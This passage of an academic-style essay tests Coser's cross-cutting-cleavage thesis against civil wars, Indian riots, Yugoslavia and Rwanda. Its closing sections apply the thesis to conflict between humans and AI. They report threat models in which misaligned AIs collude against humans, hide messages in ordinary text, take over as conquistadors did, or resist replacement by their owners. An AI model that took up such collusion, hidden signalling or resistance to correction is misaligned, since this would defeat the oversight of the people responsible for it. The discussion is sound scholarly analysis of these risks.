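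Wars can also change which cleavage people fight over without changing anyone's group memberships. In Kashmir, the secular nationalists of the Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front were prominent when the uprising began in 1989, but Islamists largely displaced them in the 1990s. Toft classified the whole war as centrally religious. Bormann and colleagues objected that a religious turn after the war began cannot explain why it began. They found that Toft had described religion's role as ambiguous or disputed in her notes on 19 of the 41 wars she placed in that category.

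### Missing countries and missing regions

Selway's full dataset leaves out 24 countries that had a war and keeps 37. In the civil war article he acknowledged that his surveys might exclude countries with recent wars, but thought that the data went back far enough to reduce the problem. It does, but the number missing is still large. Including those countries would shrink the apparent benefit of crossing if they tended to have high crossing scores, and increase it if they tended to have low ones.

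One of Selway's side results suggests the sample may be unusual. His 2017 review describes the link between poverty and civil war as consistent across nearly all past studies. But in *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset*, he concluded that Fearon and Laitin's results on income and oil were not robust when he varied the list of wars and the measures of social structure. Social structure may explain some of what earlier researchers attributed to poverty. The sample, which has few poor, war-torn countries, may also lack the contrast that produces the usual result.

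Gaps within a country can matter just as much. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 990 are divided between two languages and two religions that cross-cut perfectly. The other ten belong to a remote minority with its own language and religion. CC for the whole sample is 0.29. If the survey team skips the minority's region because of fighting there, CC rises to 1.

This error would bias the results against the thesis, because it would make the social divisions in countries with an active insurgency look more cross-cutting than they are. Wars also change where people live, which biases the results in favour of the thesis. Nobody has measured which bias is larger, and the two may not cancel out.

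### Exclusion from power

The most important rival explanation is political. Wimmer, Cederman and Min, in *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict*, found that highly diverse states were not more prone to conflict, and attributed the risk of conflict to how ethnic groups share or lose control of the state. A group with no share in government has a reason to rebel whether or not its members share other affiliations with people outside it. Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, found that political discrimination and wealth gaps between ethnic groups predicted civil war better than conventional measures of inequality between individuals.

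Selway's control for democracy does not address this objection, because a democracy score measures how a country chooses its rulers, while exclusion depends on which ethnic groups hold office. If governments tend to exclude groups that are poor, regionally concentrated and religiously distinct, these groups will rebel more often, and cross-cutting divisions will seem to cause peace that actually results from political inclusion.

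However, exclusion could also be part of how coinciding cleavages cause war, and controlling for it would then remove some of the real effect of crossing. In 1956 Sri Lanka made Sinhala its only official language, which put Tamil speakers at a disadvantage in government employment. Few Sinhalese Buddhists had to worry that the law would hurt people of their own faith. If half the Tamils had been Buddhist, the government might have lost supporters by passing it. The best test would compare groups that their governments exclude equally but whose memberships cross to different degrees.

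Comparing groups would also avoid a problem with national scores, which combine groups that rebelled with groups that stayed quiet. Selway accepts that group-level data are better when the quiet groups account for a country's score. He gives southern Thailand as an example of how local the relevant comparison can be. Malays there may feel aggrieved because they compare themselves with ethnic Thais in their own region, and might feel less aggrieved if they compared themselves with Thais in the poorer northeast.

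Researchers have already studied wealth at the group level. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War* (2011) reports that in very unequal societies, both rich and poor ethnic groups fight more often than groups close to the national average. Deprivation alone does not easily explain why rich groups fight, but the finding is consistent with how leaders can recruit. A leader can tell members of a uniformly rich group that the state is taking their money, or members of a uniformly poor group that the state gives them nothing.

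### What a sceptic and a supporter can infer

A sceptic could accept all the correlations in these studies but explain them without Coser's thesis. Ethnic groups with their own territory find it easier to fight, and poor or excluded groups have more reason to. Cross-cutting scores might therefore only reflect differences in land, money and power, with divided loyalties having no effect of their own. This argument is strongest for region, because a scattered group would struggle to found a separate state however its members felt about their neighbours.

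A supporter of the thesis can answer that recruitment works through land and money, so finding them in the data does not count against it. Selway's result for ethnicity and religion is especially useful here because it does not depend on income or territory in the same way. But it is a single result that depends on an interaction and concerns two identities that people in some countries treat as one.

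Country scores cannot settle this disagreement, because recruitment fails whether people are unwilling to join, can refuse safely or are hard to reach. Selway's 2017 review called for tests of the specific mechanisms. Researchers could interview people whom rebels approached during the same war, in both mixed and uniform districts, and ask those who refused what consequences they faced.

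## Everyday ties, riots and massacres

A rebel army has to keep its recruits for years, but a riot needs a crowd only for an evening. Most of the crowd then goes home to the same streets and jobs. The obstacles that stop a rebel leader therefore do less to prevent a riot, and more depends on what people do in the hours after a rumour or a street fight.

Suppose word spreads in Town B that Protestants have beaten a Catholic boy to death. If Catholic and Protestant weavers belong to one union, a Catholic can ask a Protestant workmate what happened, and may learn that the boy fell off a wall. Shopkeepers who serve both faiths will lose money if the town burns, so they have a reason to spread the correction and call the police early. Union officers can also order their members to stay home, and can expel anyone who throws a stone.

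People can police their own group without having ties to the other. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) that two groups can keep the peace if each punishes its own members for attacking outsiders and trusts the other to do the same. But checking rumours and protecting shared trade require contact, so research on riots has concentrated on workplaces and clubs.

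### Calicut and Aligarh

The best-known evidence comes from India. Varshney's *Ethnic Conflict and Civil Society* (2001) summarised a project that he published as a book the following year. He and Steven Wilkinson had compiled data on Hindu–Muslim riots from 1950 to 1995, which killed 7,173 people. Villages, where most Indians lived, accounted for less than 4% of the deaths, while eight cities with 18% of the urban population accounted for 46%.

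Varshney wanted to know why riots kept recurring in the same few cities. He compared three riot-prone cities with three peaceful ones that had similar shares of Muslims: Aligarh with Calicut, Hyderabad with Lucknow, and Ahmedabad with Surat.

Aligarh, in northern India, and Calicut, in the south, were both 36–38% Muslim. Between 1989 and 1992, Hindu nationalists campaigned to destroy a mosque in Ayodhya, and both cities had rumours and small clashes. People in Calicut heard that someone had thrown pigs into mosques and that Muslims had attacked a famous Hindu temple. Peace committees with members from both religions worked with the press and local officials to refute the stories, and no riot followed. In Aligarh, two large newspapers falsely reported that Muslim staff at the university hospital were murdering Hindu patients. Gangs of Hindus went out to kill Muslims and dragged some off a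 train. Nearly 70 people died in several days of violence.

Aligarh also had neighbourhood committees, but their members often came from only one religion. They took turns on night watch, collected weapons and passed on rumours that nobody present could check. Committees set up to police a neighbourhood can evidently help residents prepare for violence as well as prevent it.

Varshney's team surveyed 100 to 140 households in each city. In Calicut, 83% of Hindus and Muslims said they often ate together, compared with 54% in Aligarh. About 90% of Calicut families said their children played together, compared with 42% in Aligarh.

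Working life differed even more. In Calicut, 11 of the 26 registered trade associations had officers from more than one religion, and one rice dealer described deals worth more than $30,000 made on trust alone. The porters in the bazaar, about 60% Hindu and 40% Muslim, had joined mixed unions. In Aligarh, unions barely existed, and the traders' association split in the 1980s after a dispute over whether to support a political party.

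Mixed organisations also affected what politicians dared to do. The leader of the Hindu nationalist party in Calicut told Varshney that hostility between Hindus and Muslims would win it votes. He held back because voters might blame the party for ending decades of peace.

### Clubs and neighbours

Varshney distinguished associations, such as unions and business groups, from everyday contact, such as eating together or visiting. He thought both helped dampen conflict, but he called associations "sturdier and stronger" in a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002).

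One of his reasons is that linking every pair in a population of N people takes N(N − 1)/2 ties. That is 124,750 ties in a village of 500, but about 245 billion in a city of 700,000, roughly the size of Calicut. An association can connect thousands of people through a few officers. However, the formula overstates the difficulty, since stopping a rumour takes only a few trusted routes between the two sides.

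Varshney's other reason is more convincing. Gangs can break up friendships between neighbours by making a mixed street dangerous. Older residents of Aligarh remembered neighbourhoods being much more mixed in the 1930s and 1940s, before families moved away to live among people of their own religion. A business association is harder to break up through intimidation, because it has money, officers and members who would lose income from a split.

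A smaller comparison from Northern Ireland shows a similar pattern. John Darby studied three mixed communities in Greater Belfast, all of which had segregated churches, schools and political parties. The one that stayed quiet after the late 1960s also had mixed clubs for football, bowling and many other sports, and a mixed club for single parents.

### Did the peace come first?

People are more likely to join a mixed club in a city where they feel safe, and a riot can destroy existing clubs. Aligarh's lost neighbourhoods show that violence can end ties, so a 1990s survey cannot establish that weak ties caused the riots.

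Varshney answered with the case of Surat, which had gone nearly seventy years without such a riot when Hindu nationalists destroyed the Ayodhya mosque in December 1992. All 192 deaths in the riot that followed were in the shantytowns, where recent migrants worked very long hours and had few organisations. In the old city, Hindu and Muslim businessmen who had worked together for years quickly formed peace committees, though there was some arson and looting. The ties in the old city existed before the riot, so the riot cannot explain them. But the shantytowns were also newer and had many more strangers, and they may have had worse policing.

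The history of the associations raises another doubt. Many date from the 1920s to the 1940s, when followers of Mahatma Gandhi founded organisations across India during the campaign for independence. Varshney found that they were more successful at uniting Hindus and Muslims where local politics was already divided along other lines, such as caste among Hindus or the split between Sunni and Shia Muslims. In those towns, weaker Hindu–Muslim conflict might explain both the associations and the later peace. This would still support Coser, because divisions within each religion would have kept either side from uniting against the other.

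Wilkinson, who helped collect the riot data, offered a different explanation in *Votes and Violence* (2004). He argued that Indian state governments order the police to stop riots when they need Muslim votes. Calicut and Aligarh are in different states, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of clubs from the effect of police. Surat and Ahmedabad are a better test because they share a state government.

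Gujarat, the state that contains both cities, had another wave of violence in 2002. In an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Varshney noted that the worst violence was in the three towns he had already listed as the state's most riot-prone. This confirms that riots recur in the same places, but they would do so whether the cause was weak clubs, biased police or established gangs.

Varshney limited his argument to riots. He expected that a government determined to organise a massacre and willing to use its army could overcome local ties.

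### Mixed districts in Indonesia

Varshney later worked with Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway on Indonesia, where Muslims and Christians fought in several regions around the fall of President Suharto in 1998. The three researchers gave each district two CC scores, one for how far religion cut across income and one for how far it cut across place of residence. They compared these scores with incidents and deaths between 1997 and 2014.

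The results went against the thesis. Where religion and income crossed more, incidents were no more common, but many more people died. The coefficient implies about 16 times as many deaths in a district that scored 0.2 higher. In urban districts, a higher score for religion and residence means more mixed neighbourhoods, and a score 0.3 higher went with 1.8 times as many incidents and 2.5 times as many deaths. In rural districts, mixed villages had no consistent effect on the number of incidents.

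The figure of 16 is too large to take literally. More than half the districts had no deaths, while one had 1,992, nearly a third of the total. The estimates for 2004 to 2014 alone were not statistically significant. The heaviest losses were in rural North Maluku, where most villages had only one religion. In October 1999, Christians there razed all sixteen villages of Muslim settlers in one area, and some 16,000 people fled. That episode fits Coser's expectations much better than the national pattern.

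Gubler and colleagues suggest that economic equality can threaten a prosperous majority. In Poso, a district on the island of Sulawesi, Christians had long held most government jobs. As Muslims moved in and won more of these posts, the two groups competed for them, especially for the office of district head, which controlled contracts and appointments. By contrast, middle-class members of the majority have few rivals from the minority when religious and income divisions coincide. This explanation is plausible, but Gubler and colleagues could not test it with their data.

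People can also live beside each other without knowing each other. Muslims and Christians in an Indonesian city may share an apartment building but spend their free time at different mosques and churches. The study is evidence against relying on the structure of cleavages to prevent riots, but it does not contradict Varshney's claim about associations, because CC scores leave out clubs and friendships.

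Political change may matter more than either. *The Institutional Basis of Intercommunal Order* attributes the violence to weakening state control as Suharto's regime collapsed. On this account, the risk was highest where official policing and local ways of keeping order did not match.

### Football and cricket

Three experiments avoid the question of which came first by assigning people to mixed groups at random.

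Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, worked with Christians whom the armed group Islamic State (ISIS) had driven from their homes. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had helped ISIS. Mousa invited Christian amateur football teams to join two-month leagues and gave every team extra players, randomly assigning Christians to some teams and Muslims to others. All the Muslim players had also fled ISIS.

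| What Christian players did | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Voted to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim on another team | +26 percentage points |
| Agreed to join a mixed team next season | +13 percentage points |
| Trained with Muslims six months later | +49 percentage points |
| Used a voucher at a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul | No detectable effect |
| Attended a mixed social event | No detectable effect |

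Goodwill reached beyond the teammates, since the prize went to a player on another team. Mousa found no sign that it reached Muslims outside football. Players with Muslim teammates were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours, and no less likely to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered. A trip to Mosul took 40 minutes by car and felt risky to many Christians, so they may have felt some goodwill towards Muslim strangers, but not enough to make the journey.

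Matt Lowe's *Types of Contact* (2021) used cricket leagues in northern India to compare the effects of having teammates and opponents from other castes. Lowe randomly assigned 1,261 young men from different castes either to month-long leagues or to a control group. Some teams were mixed and others were single-caste. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, traded goods more efficiently, and favoured their own caste less when voting on who should receive cricket rewards. Playing against other castes generally had no such benefits and sometimes did harm. These outcomes mostly concerned other men in the same area, so they are weak evidence about how the players would treat strangers.

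Lowe's result may help to explain Poso. Muslims and Christians who competed for the same government posts had plenty of contact, but as opponents.

Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren ran a similar experiment in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. They reported in 2018 that sixteen weeks of mixed computer classes did not reduce young men's prejudice. Students in mixed classes did discriminate less than students in single-religion classes, but mainly because the single-religion classes had made their members discriminate more. The watch committees in Aligarh may have had a similar effect.

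All three experiments show that organisers can create ties and that these ties change some behaviour. None of them measured whether the participants later joined a riot or whether their towns had one.

### Mixed marriages in Yugoslavia

Botev (1994), in *Where East Meets West*, used marriage records to show that popular accounts exaggerated how common ethnic intermarriage was in Yugoslavia. When the country broke up in 1991, American newspapers described thousands of mixed families caught between the armies. In the records, about 12% of marriages between the early 1960s and 1989 joined people from different ethnic groups, and the rate did not clearly rise. It ranged from 5% in Kosovo to 28% in Vojvodina, in northern Serbia.

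The 1981 census shows how few of these marriages joined the groups that later fought.

| Ethnic group | Married people with a Serb spouse, 1981 | Main war with Serb forces in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Montenegrins | about 15% | None |
| Croats | about 4% | Croatia and Bosnia |
| Muslims (now usually called Bosniaks) | 1.1% | Bosnia |
| Albanians | 0.4% | Kosovo |

The pattern fits the thesis, but marriage may have been a sign of good relations rather than their cause. Serbs and Montenegrins, for example, shared a language and the Orthodox faith. Group size also affects intermarriage rates, because members of a small group meet more outsiders, so Croats and Serbs were more willing to marry out than their low rates suggest.

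National averages can also hide local differences in intermarriage. The political scientist V. P. Gagnon made this objection in a letter about a related article by Botev, arguing that the relevant rates were those in the areas where people fought. The news agency IPS puts the 1991 rate at 27% in Croatia and 17% in Bosnia, both above Botev's national rate, and reports that about 30% of newlyweds in central Sarajevo and in Mostar had married someone from another group. These figures may not be directly comparable with Botev's, since a rate for new marriages can differ from a rate for all existing couples.

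Intermarriage was therefore never as common across Yugoslavia as newspapers made it seem. It was much more common in Sarajevo and Mostar, and both cities suffered terribly in the war.

### Rwanda

In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi shared a language and a religion, belonged to the same clans and often married each other. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi.

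Rwandans who shared a clan or came from mixed marriages still had a single official ethnic group. Identity cards introduced under Belgian colonial rule recorded it, and children took their father's group, so someone with a Hutu father and a Tutsi mother was officially Hutu. Militiamen at a roadblock had to read only one word on the card to learn a person's group, and a shared clan gave no protection.

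Personal networks also helped the organisers. In *Antisocial Capital* (2014), Omar McDoom mapped the relationships of 116 residents of one Rwandan community. Participants in the violence had larger networks than non-participants and more ties to other participants. Ties to relatives and neighbours were especially strong predictors of participation. The study shows that having many ties does not in itself keep people from taking part. Knowing people who stayed out did not make someone less likely to join, but those people were not necessarily Tutsi, so the study does not directly measure how much friendships across the ethnic line restrained anyone.

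For *Killing Neighbors* (2009), Lee Ann Fujii interviewed people in two rural communities, including some who had killed. She found that local leaders recruited Hutu men through family and acquaintances, whom the men found difficult to refuse. Once in a group, they kept killing partly because the others did. Yet friendships with Tutsi still led some of the same men to warn or hide people they knew when the group was not watching.

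### Why ties give way

Neighbours can restrain only people who depend on them. The Bosnian Serb army shelled Sarajevo from the surrounding hills, and friendships among the city's residents could not stop the gun crews. The same problem arose on a smaller scale in Aligarh, where gangs protected by politicians did not need the goodwill of the people they attacked.

Armed men can also kill the people who connect the two sides. In the summer of 1991, Josip Reihl-Kir, a police chief in eastern Croatia, was driving between Serb and Croat villages to persuade people to take down their barricades. A Croat gunman killed him at a roadblock on 1 July. On the first full day of the Rwandan genocide, soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a Hutu who opposed the extremists. Simmel expected groups at war to drive out their mediators. After a few such killings, everyone else also learns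 that talking to the other side is dangerous, and people come under suspicion for ties that once gave them influence.

Fear can divide people who don't want to fight. Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast argued in *The Rationality of Fear* (1999) that even a small chance of attack can lead ordinary people to support extremists, because being wrong about the danger could do them so much harm. Suppose that preparing for an attack does a family 1 unit of harm, and being caught unprepared does 100. The family will prepare if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 1%. Years of friendship with the neighbours might lower its estimate from 20% to 5%, but the family would still buy a gun. The neighbours then notice the gun and become more afraid too.

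The anthropologist Tone Bringa recorded a similar change in *We Are All Neighbours* (1993), a film about a village of Muslims and Croats in central Bosnia. As the fighting came closer, people who had insisted that the war would not divide them stopped visiting one another. Croat forces attacked the village in April 1993, and its Muslims had to flee.

Contact fails at this stage because trusting a friend is no longer enough to make people feel safe. A Muslim villager might trust a Croat friend completely and still doubt that the friend could stop the soldiers or would dare to try.

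### Would it have been worse without the ties?

A supporter of the thesis can reply that the violence in Bosnia and Rwanda would have come sooner, or killed more people, if the groups had been strangers. This may be true, but if both peace and massacre are taken as support for the thesis, no evidence could refute it. The reply needs a prediction that could fail, such as that places with more ties between groups stay peaceful longer than others facing the same crisis.

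McDoom tested a version of this in another 2014 article, *Predicting Violence within Genocide*. The assassination of Rwanda's president on 6 April 1994 affected the whole country at once, but the killing began on different days in different places. Across Rwanda's 145 communes, the main units of local government, it began later where Hutu and Tutsi lived more intermixed, and also where extremists had weaker political control. This is the best evidence that ties slowed the violence, although living intermixed is only a rough guide to who knew whom.

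Delaying violence does not necessarily save lives. In Butare, a southern region with many mixed families, the prefect opposed the killing and the region stayed mostly calm for almost two weeks. Tutsi from elsewhere fled there. The government then dismissed the prefect and sent in soldiers, and the massacres that followed were among the worst in the country. The time gained through these ties helped only people who escaped before the soldiers came, and no outside force arrived to protect the rest.

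To find out whether ties reduce deaths, researchers would need to compare places that the same armed force reached and count the dead as a share of those at risk. They would also need records of ties from before the violence, such as marriage registers and union membership lists, because survivors' memories of their neighbours are likely to have changed. Yugoslavia's registers might make such a town-by-town comparison possible for Bosnia.

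Randomly created ties would provide a stronger test. Mousa suggested that future research examine whether local cohesion protects communities from later shocks, such as renewed violence or hostile political campaigns. If organisers set up mixed leagues in towns chosen by lot, researchers could compare those towns with the rest when the next crisis came. They would need dozens of towns and might have to wait many years for an answer.

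## Whether AI systems inside firms and states meet the conditions

Some researchers worry about a future conflict between people and AI systems, especially *misaligned* ones, whose goals differ from what their developers or users intended. Coser's thesis gives a reason to think such a conflict would stay limited. AI systems work inside firms and states that compete with one another, so a war of all AIs against all humans would divide every organisation that uses them.

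Suppose two rival banks both rely on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. To join a war between AIs and humans, the agents at one bank would have to attack the people they work with and side with the agents of a competitor. Military AIs on opposite sides of a border would have to do the same. Any agent that stayed with its employer could warn the staff and help them resist. A bank whose agents kept working would also take customers from one whose agents had rebelled.

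The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has defended a version of this argument in online discussions. He expects AIs to conflict with each other, as people do, and thinks a future war is more likely to divide the AIs, with humans on each side, than to set AIs against humans. He also doubts that misalignment would be the main cause. An AI that served North Korea instead of the American company that built it would still be aligned with somebody. In his view, most wars happen because the institutions that keep the peace among parties with different values break down.

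Barnett predicts who would be on which side in such wars, but not how many people they would kill. He accepts that AI could make war more likely in other ways, such as by speeding up the invention of weapons. Coser goes further and predicts that conflicts along many different lines will each be less dangerous.

### Rivals that unite against a third party

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on an AI safety forum, accepts that AIs with different goals would be hostile to one another but argues that they would still cooperate against humans, mainly because they could communicate with each other much faster than with people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.)

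It illustrates this with two industrial nations, old enemies, that both arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. Between two of the tribe's visits, they discover the scheme, use it in bargaining with each other, and make each other offers the tribe can't match, though they like each other no more than before.

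The essay also describes forms of cooperation among AIs that people could not join. AIs might hide messages in ordinary text, or jointly build a new AI whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that they could predict one another's actions without exchanging messages.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), describes conquests that succeeded even though the conquerors fought each other. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico against orders and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro's men fought a civil war while conquering Peru. Others in the AI safety community extend the comparison to European powers in general, which often fought each other but still divided up much of Africa and Asia. In 1900, for example, eight powers, including Britain, Germany and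 Russia, sent troops to suppress the Boxer uprising in China. By 1917 all eight had entered the First World War, on opposing sides.

One reply to the forum essay is that colonial powers competed far more than they cooperated, and that indigenous peoples often chose sides among them. The choice seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The essay's defence is to ask how often indigenous peoples ended up better off by playing one colonial power against another.

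The Mexican case supports part of Barnett's forecast but makes it less reassuring. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital. Natives fought on both sides, yet the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled their allies too. Kokotajlo suggests that AI could take over in a similar way, with people who have AI advisers defeating people who don't, and the advisers in charge by the end.

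### Which second division counts

Whether the human–AI line crosses another division depends on which division it is. Suppose that 600 humans and 400 AIs work for two rival firms, and each firm has 300 of the humans and 200 of the AIs. Knowing that a worker is an AI gives no clue to which firm it works for, so Selway's index, CC, is 1. Rae and Taylor's index is also as high as in Town B:

CF = (0.6² + 0.4²) + (0.5² + 0.5²) − 2(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.52 + 0.50 − 0.52 = 0.50

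The result reverses if the second division is legal personhood, the status that allows someone to own property, sign contracts and sue. All 600 humans have it and none of the 400 AIs do. The expected counts are 360, 240, 240 and 160, and each observed count differs from the expected one by 240, so χ² is 1,000, as in Saturn, and CC is 0. CF is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2(0.6² + 0.4²), which is also 0.

The table adds a case in which one firm uses all the AIs and the other has only human workers.

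| Second division | Humans | AIs | CC | CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, AIs in both firms | 300 and 300 | 200 and 200 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Employer, AIs in one firm | 100 and 500 | 400 and 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Legal personhood (with and without) | 600 and 0 | 0 and 400 | 0 | 0 |

Like legal personhood, several other divisions separate humans from AIs. Humans can vote, need food and cannot be copied, while an AI's owner can copy it or switch it off. The argument that shared employers dampen conflict depends on the employer mattering more than all of these divisions. That may be true when two firms compete for a contract. But in a dispute over whether firms may delete or retrain AIs without limit, every AI that could care about the outcome would have the same interest, whichever firm used it.

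If a law gave every AI legal personhood, all 1,000 individuals would be in one category and CC would be undefined, as in the converted Saturn. The law would remove a division that reinforces the human–AI line, but any cross-cutting would still have to come from other divisions.

### Loyalty to a firm

A Catholic weaver feels cross-pressure only because both the union and the parish matter to the weaver. An AI's place in a firm may not matter to it in that way. A misaligned system could work hard simply because the firm would replace it if it worked poorly. If the system came to expect that a rebellion would succeed, it would lose that motive just when the firm needed its loyalty.

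Contributors to the forum discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* disagreed about whether working with people would create a stronger attachment. Kokotajlo asked what would happen if developers scanned the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann and ran billions of copies of him as workers, and the copies decided they should be in charge. The reply was that the copies would probably not decide anything collectively, because cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is difficult, and that most would end up working for their creators or the people they worked with most closely.

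If this is right, shared work could create the loyalty that the argument depends on. But current AI systems may lack the human capacity for friendship that a copy of von Neumann would presumably have. The same contributor conceded that humans could lose power even if AIs coordinated badly.

Developers might try to create the loyalty deliberately. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes giving each AI "a strong national identity as part of a human state", with some political and legal rights, so that it identifies with that state rather than with other AIs. This comes close to making nationality cut across the human–AI line. Goldstein also suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, because a clear border might keep a war limited. That would have the opposite effect on cleavages, because geography would then coincide with the human–AI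 line. Regional concentration is also one of the conditions that make human rebellions easier to organise.

People also acquire memberships they did not choose, such as a childhood religion, but nobody can change those attachments overnight. A developer can retrain an AI, and a firm can move it to another department or sell it. Crossing memberships are therefore easier to create and destroy for AIs than for people. Someone who stole a model could try to train away its loyalty. A developer could try to make the loyalty permanent, but the AI might then also resist legitimate correction.

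Strong loyalty to a firm also puts people outside it at risk. An AI devoted to one bank would be harder to recruit into a general rebellion, but it might help the bank deceive regulators or harm its customers. On Coser's argument, an AI would need several limited loyalties, including some to people outside the firm.

### Something to lose

The Tonga wives who pressed for a settlement had family on both sides to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law a capable AI would have nothing comparable to lose. Companies own the systems they build and can switch them off or reprogram them. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to replace it. The system has an equally strong reason to resist, since it could no longer pursue its goals once replaced. Threats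 of punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and a mutual attack is worth 1, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the victim gets 0. A side that attacks then gets 4 instead of 3 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks.

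Trade could change that calculation. If peace also brought each side 10 units of long-run trade, staying at peace with a peaceful opponent would be worth 13, while attacking it would be worth 4. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1 instead of 0. In this invented example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

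Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs sign contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. They think small bargains between humans and AIs are more credible than a single peace treaty, which they consider unworkable because no court could enforce it and a successful attack would leave nobody to sue. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each completed exchange would give both sides a reason to protect the next. They argue that these rights would do more than a right not to be switched off, because that right creates no new wealth and humans could not credibly promise to respect it forever.

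The proposal fits Coser's preference for many limited ties. It also resembles the business partnerships between Hindus and Muslims that Varshney credited with keeping the peace in Calicut. However, owning property could help AIs act together as well as trade with people. Goldstein's paper on war describes a possible path from strikes at companies that use AI workers to pooled funds, AI police forces and eventually taxes. Owning money would make each step easier for AIs. Salib and Goldstein consider the related worry that AIs would use contracts to gain power, but they expect the incentives for peace to be stronger.

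The plan also works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs could gain from hiring people even if AIs were better at every task. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research, and a person needs five hours to do bookkeeping that the AI could finish in one. The AI gains by paying the person anything less than $200 an hour, because it can use the hour it saves to earn $1,000 from research.

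That answer depends on AI labour staying scarce. If a firm could run another copy of the AI for $2 an hour, nobody would pay a person more than 40 cents an hour for the same bookkeeping. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AIs could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grows. People might then still find work but be unable to live on the pay.

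### Why a bargain might fail

Two sides can fail to agree even when they have a great deal to lose. Goldstein starts from a standard model in which AIs and humans divide resources worth 1, and a war would destroy a share *d* of them. If AIs would win with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to them and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives the AIs between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than war.

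A commenter on the forum post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that different values alone do not make war likely. Economists' models already assume that people have different goals, and war is usually costlier than trade.

Goldstein thinks the usual reasons for optimism are weaker between AIs and humans, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war that would leave 0.8 of the pot. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may also assume that AIs will always obey.

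The balance of power will also keep changing, so a deal that suits both sides today may not suit AIs that are much stronger next year. Humans who expect this have a reason to attack early, and AIs that expect the attack have a reason to strike first. Compromise is especially hard over a switch that turns AIs off or a right for AIs to improve themselves, because any agreement on these would itself shift the balance.

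If a war started, it might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes respect obvious boundaries, such as a river or the difference between soldiers and civilians, because both sides have something similar to protect. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities, so an attack on AIs could kill many people.

Cross-cutting ties affect each of these problems differently. People who work beside AIs would probably judge their abilities better than outsiders would, which could reduce disagreement about who would win a war. Shared buildings and power supplies would make war more destructive, which would widen the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting, but they would also remove boundaries that might keep the war small. Working in the same firm would do little to solve the problem created by a shift in power that both sides could foresee.

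*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* models AIs as one party and humans as another, which contradicts the argument from cross-cutting memberships. A reader raised this objection under a forum post of the same title that introduced the paper. Goldstein replied that the model does not need every AI to join, only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with a human state. Dividing the AIs between firms therefore helps only if no single AI or group becomes that powerful.

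### AIs as go-betweens

Like a Nuer leopard-skin chief, an AI mediator would need standing on both sides. Humans and other AIs would each have to believe its account of what the other intended. It would also need enough independence to press its own side for concessions.

Firms and governments may prefer AIs without that independence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if humans successfully control them, "do not form independent power bases" or challenge authority out of personal conviction. But this removes much of what makes a human go-between effective. An official with followers and a reputation can refuse to pass on a threat, whereas an AI's owner could replace a system that refused with a more obedient one the same day. The purge of mediators that Simmel observed in groups at war would then be quick and easy.

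Some AIs might still side with humans for their own reasons. According to one reply to the essay on mutually misaligned AIs, systems that partly share human goals would form a coalition around humanity, and the remaining AIs would unite against that coalition. The partly aligned AIs would share interests with both sides, although they might be more useful as allies than as mediators.

People with close ties to AI systems could also act as go-betweens. Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people describe AI systems as close friends, and that some have AI romantic partners. These people would have something to lose in a conflict, like a Nuer man with in-laws on the other side. But other humans might dismiss them as dupes, and a company usually controls what the companion says. It is also unclear whether an AI companion would lose anything it valued if the relationship ended.

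### Recruiting copies

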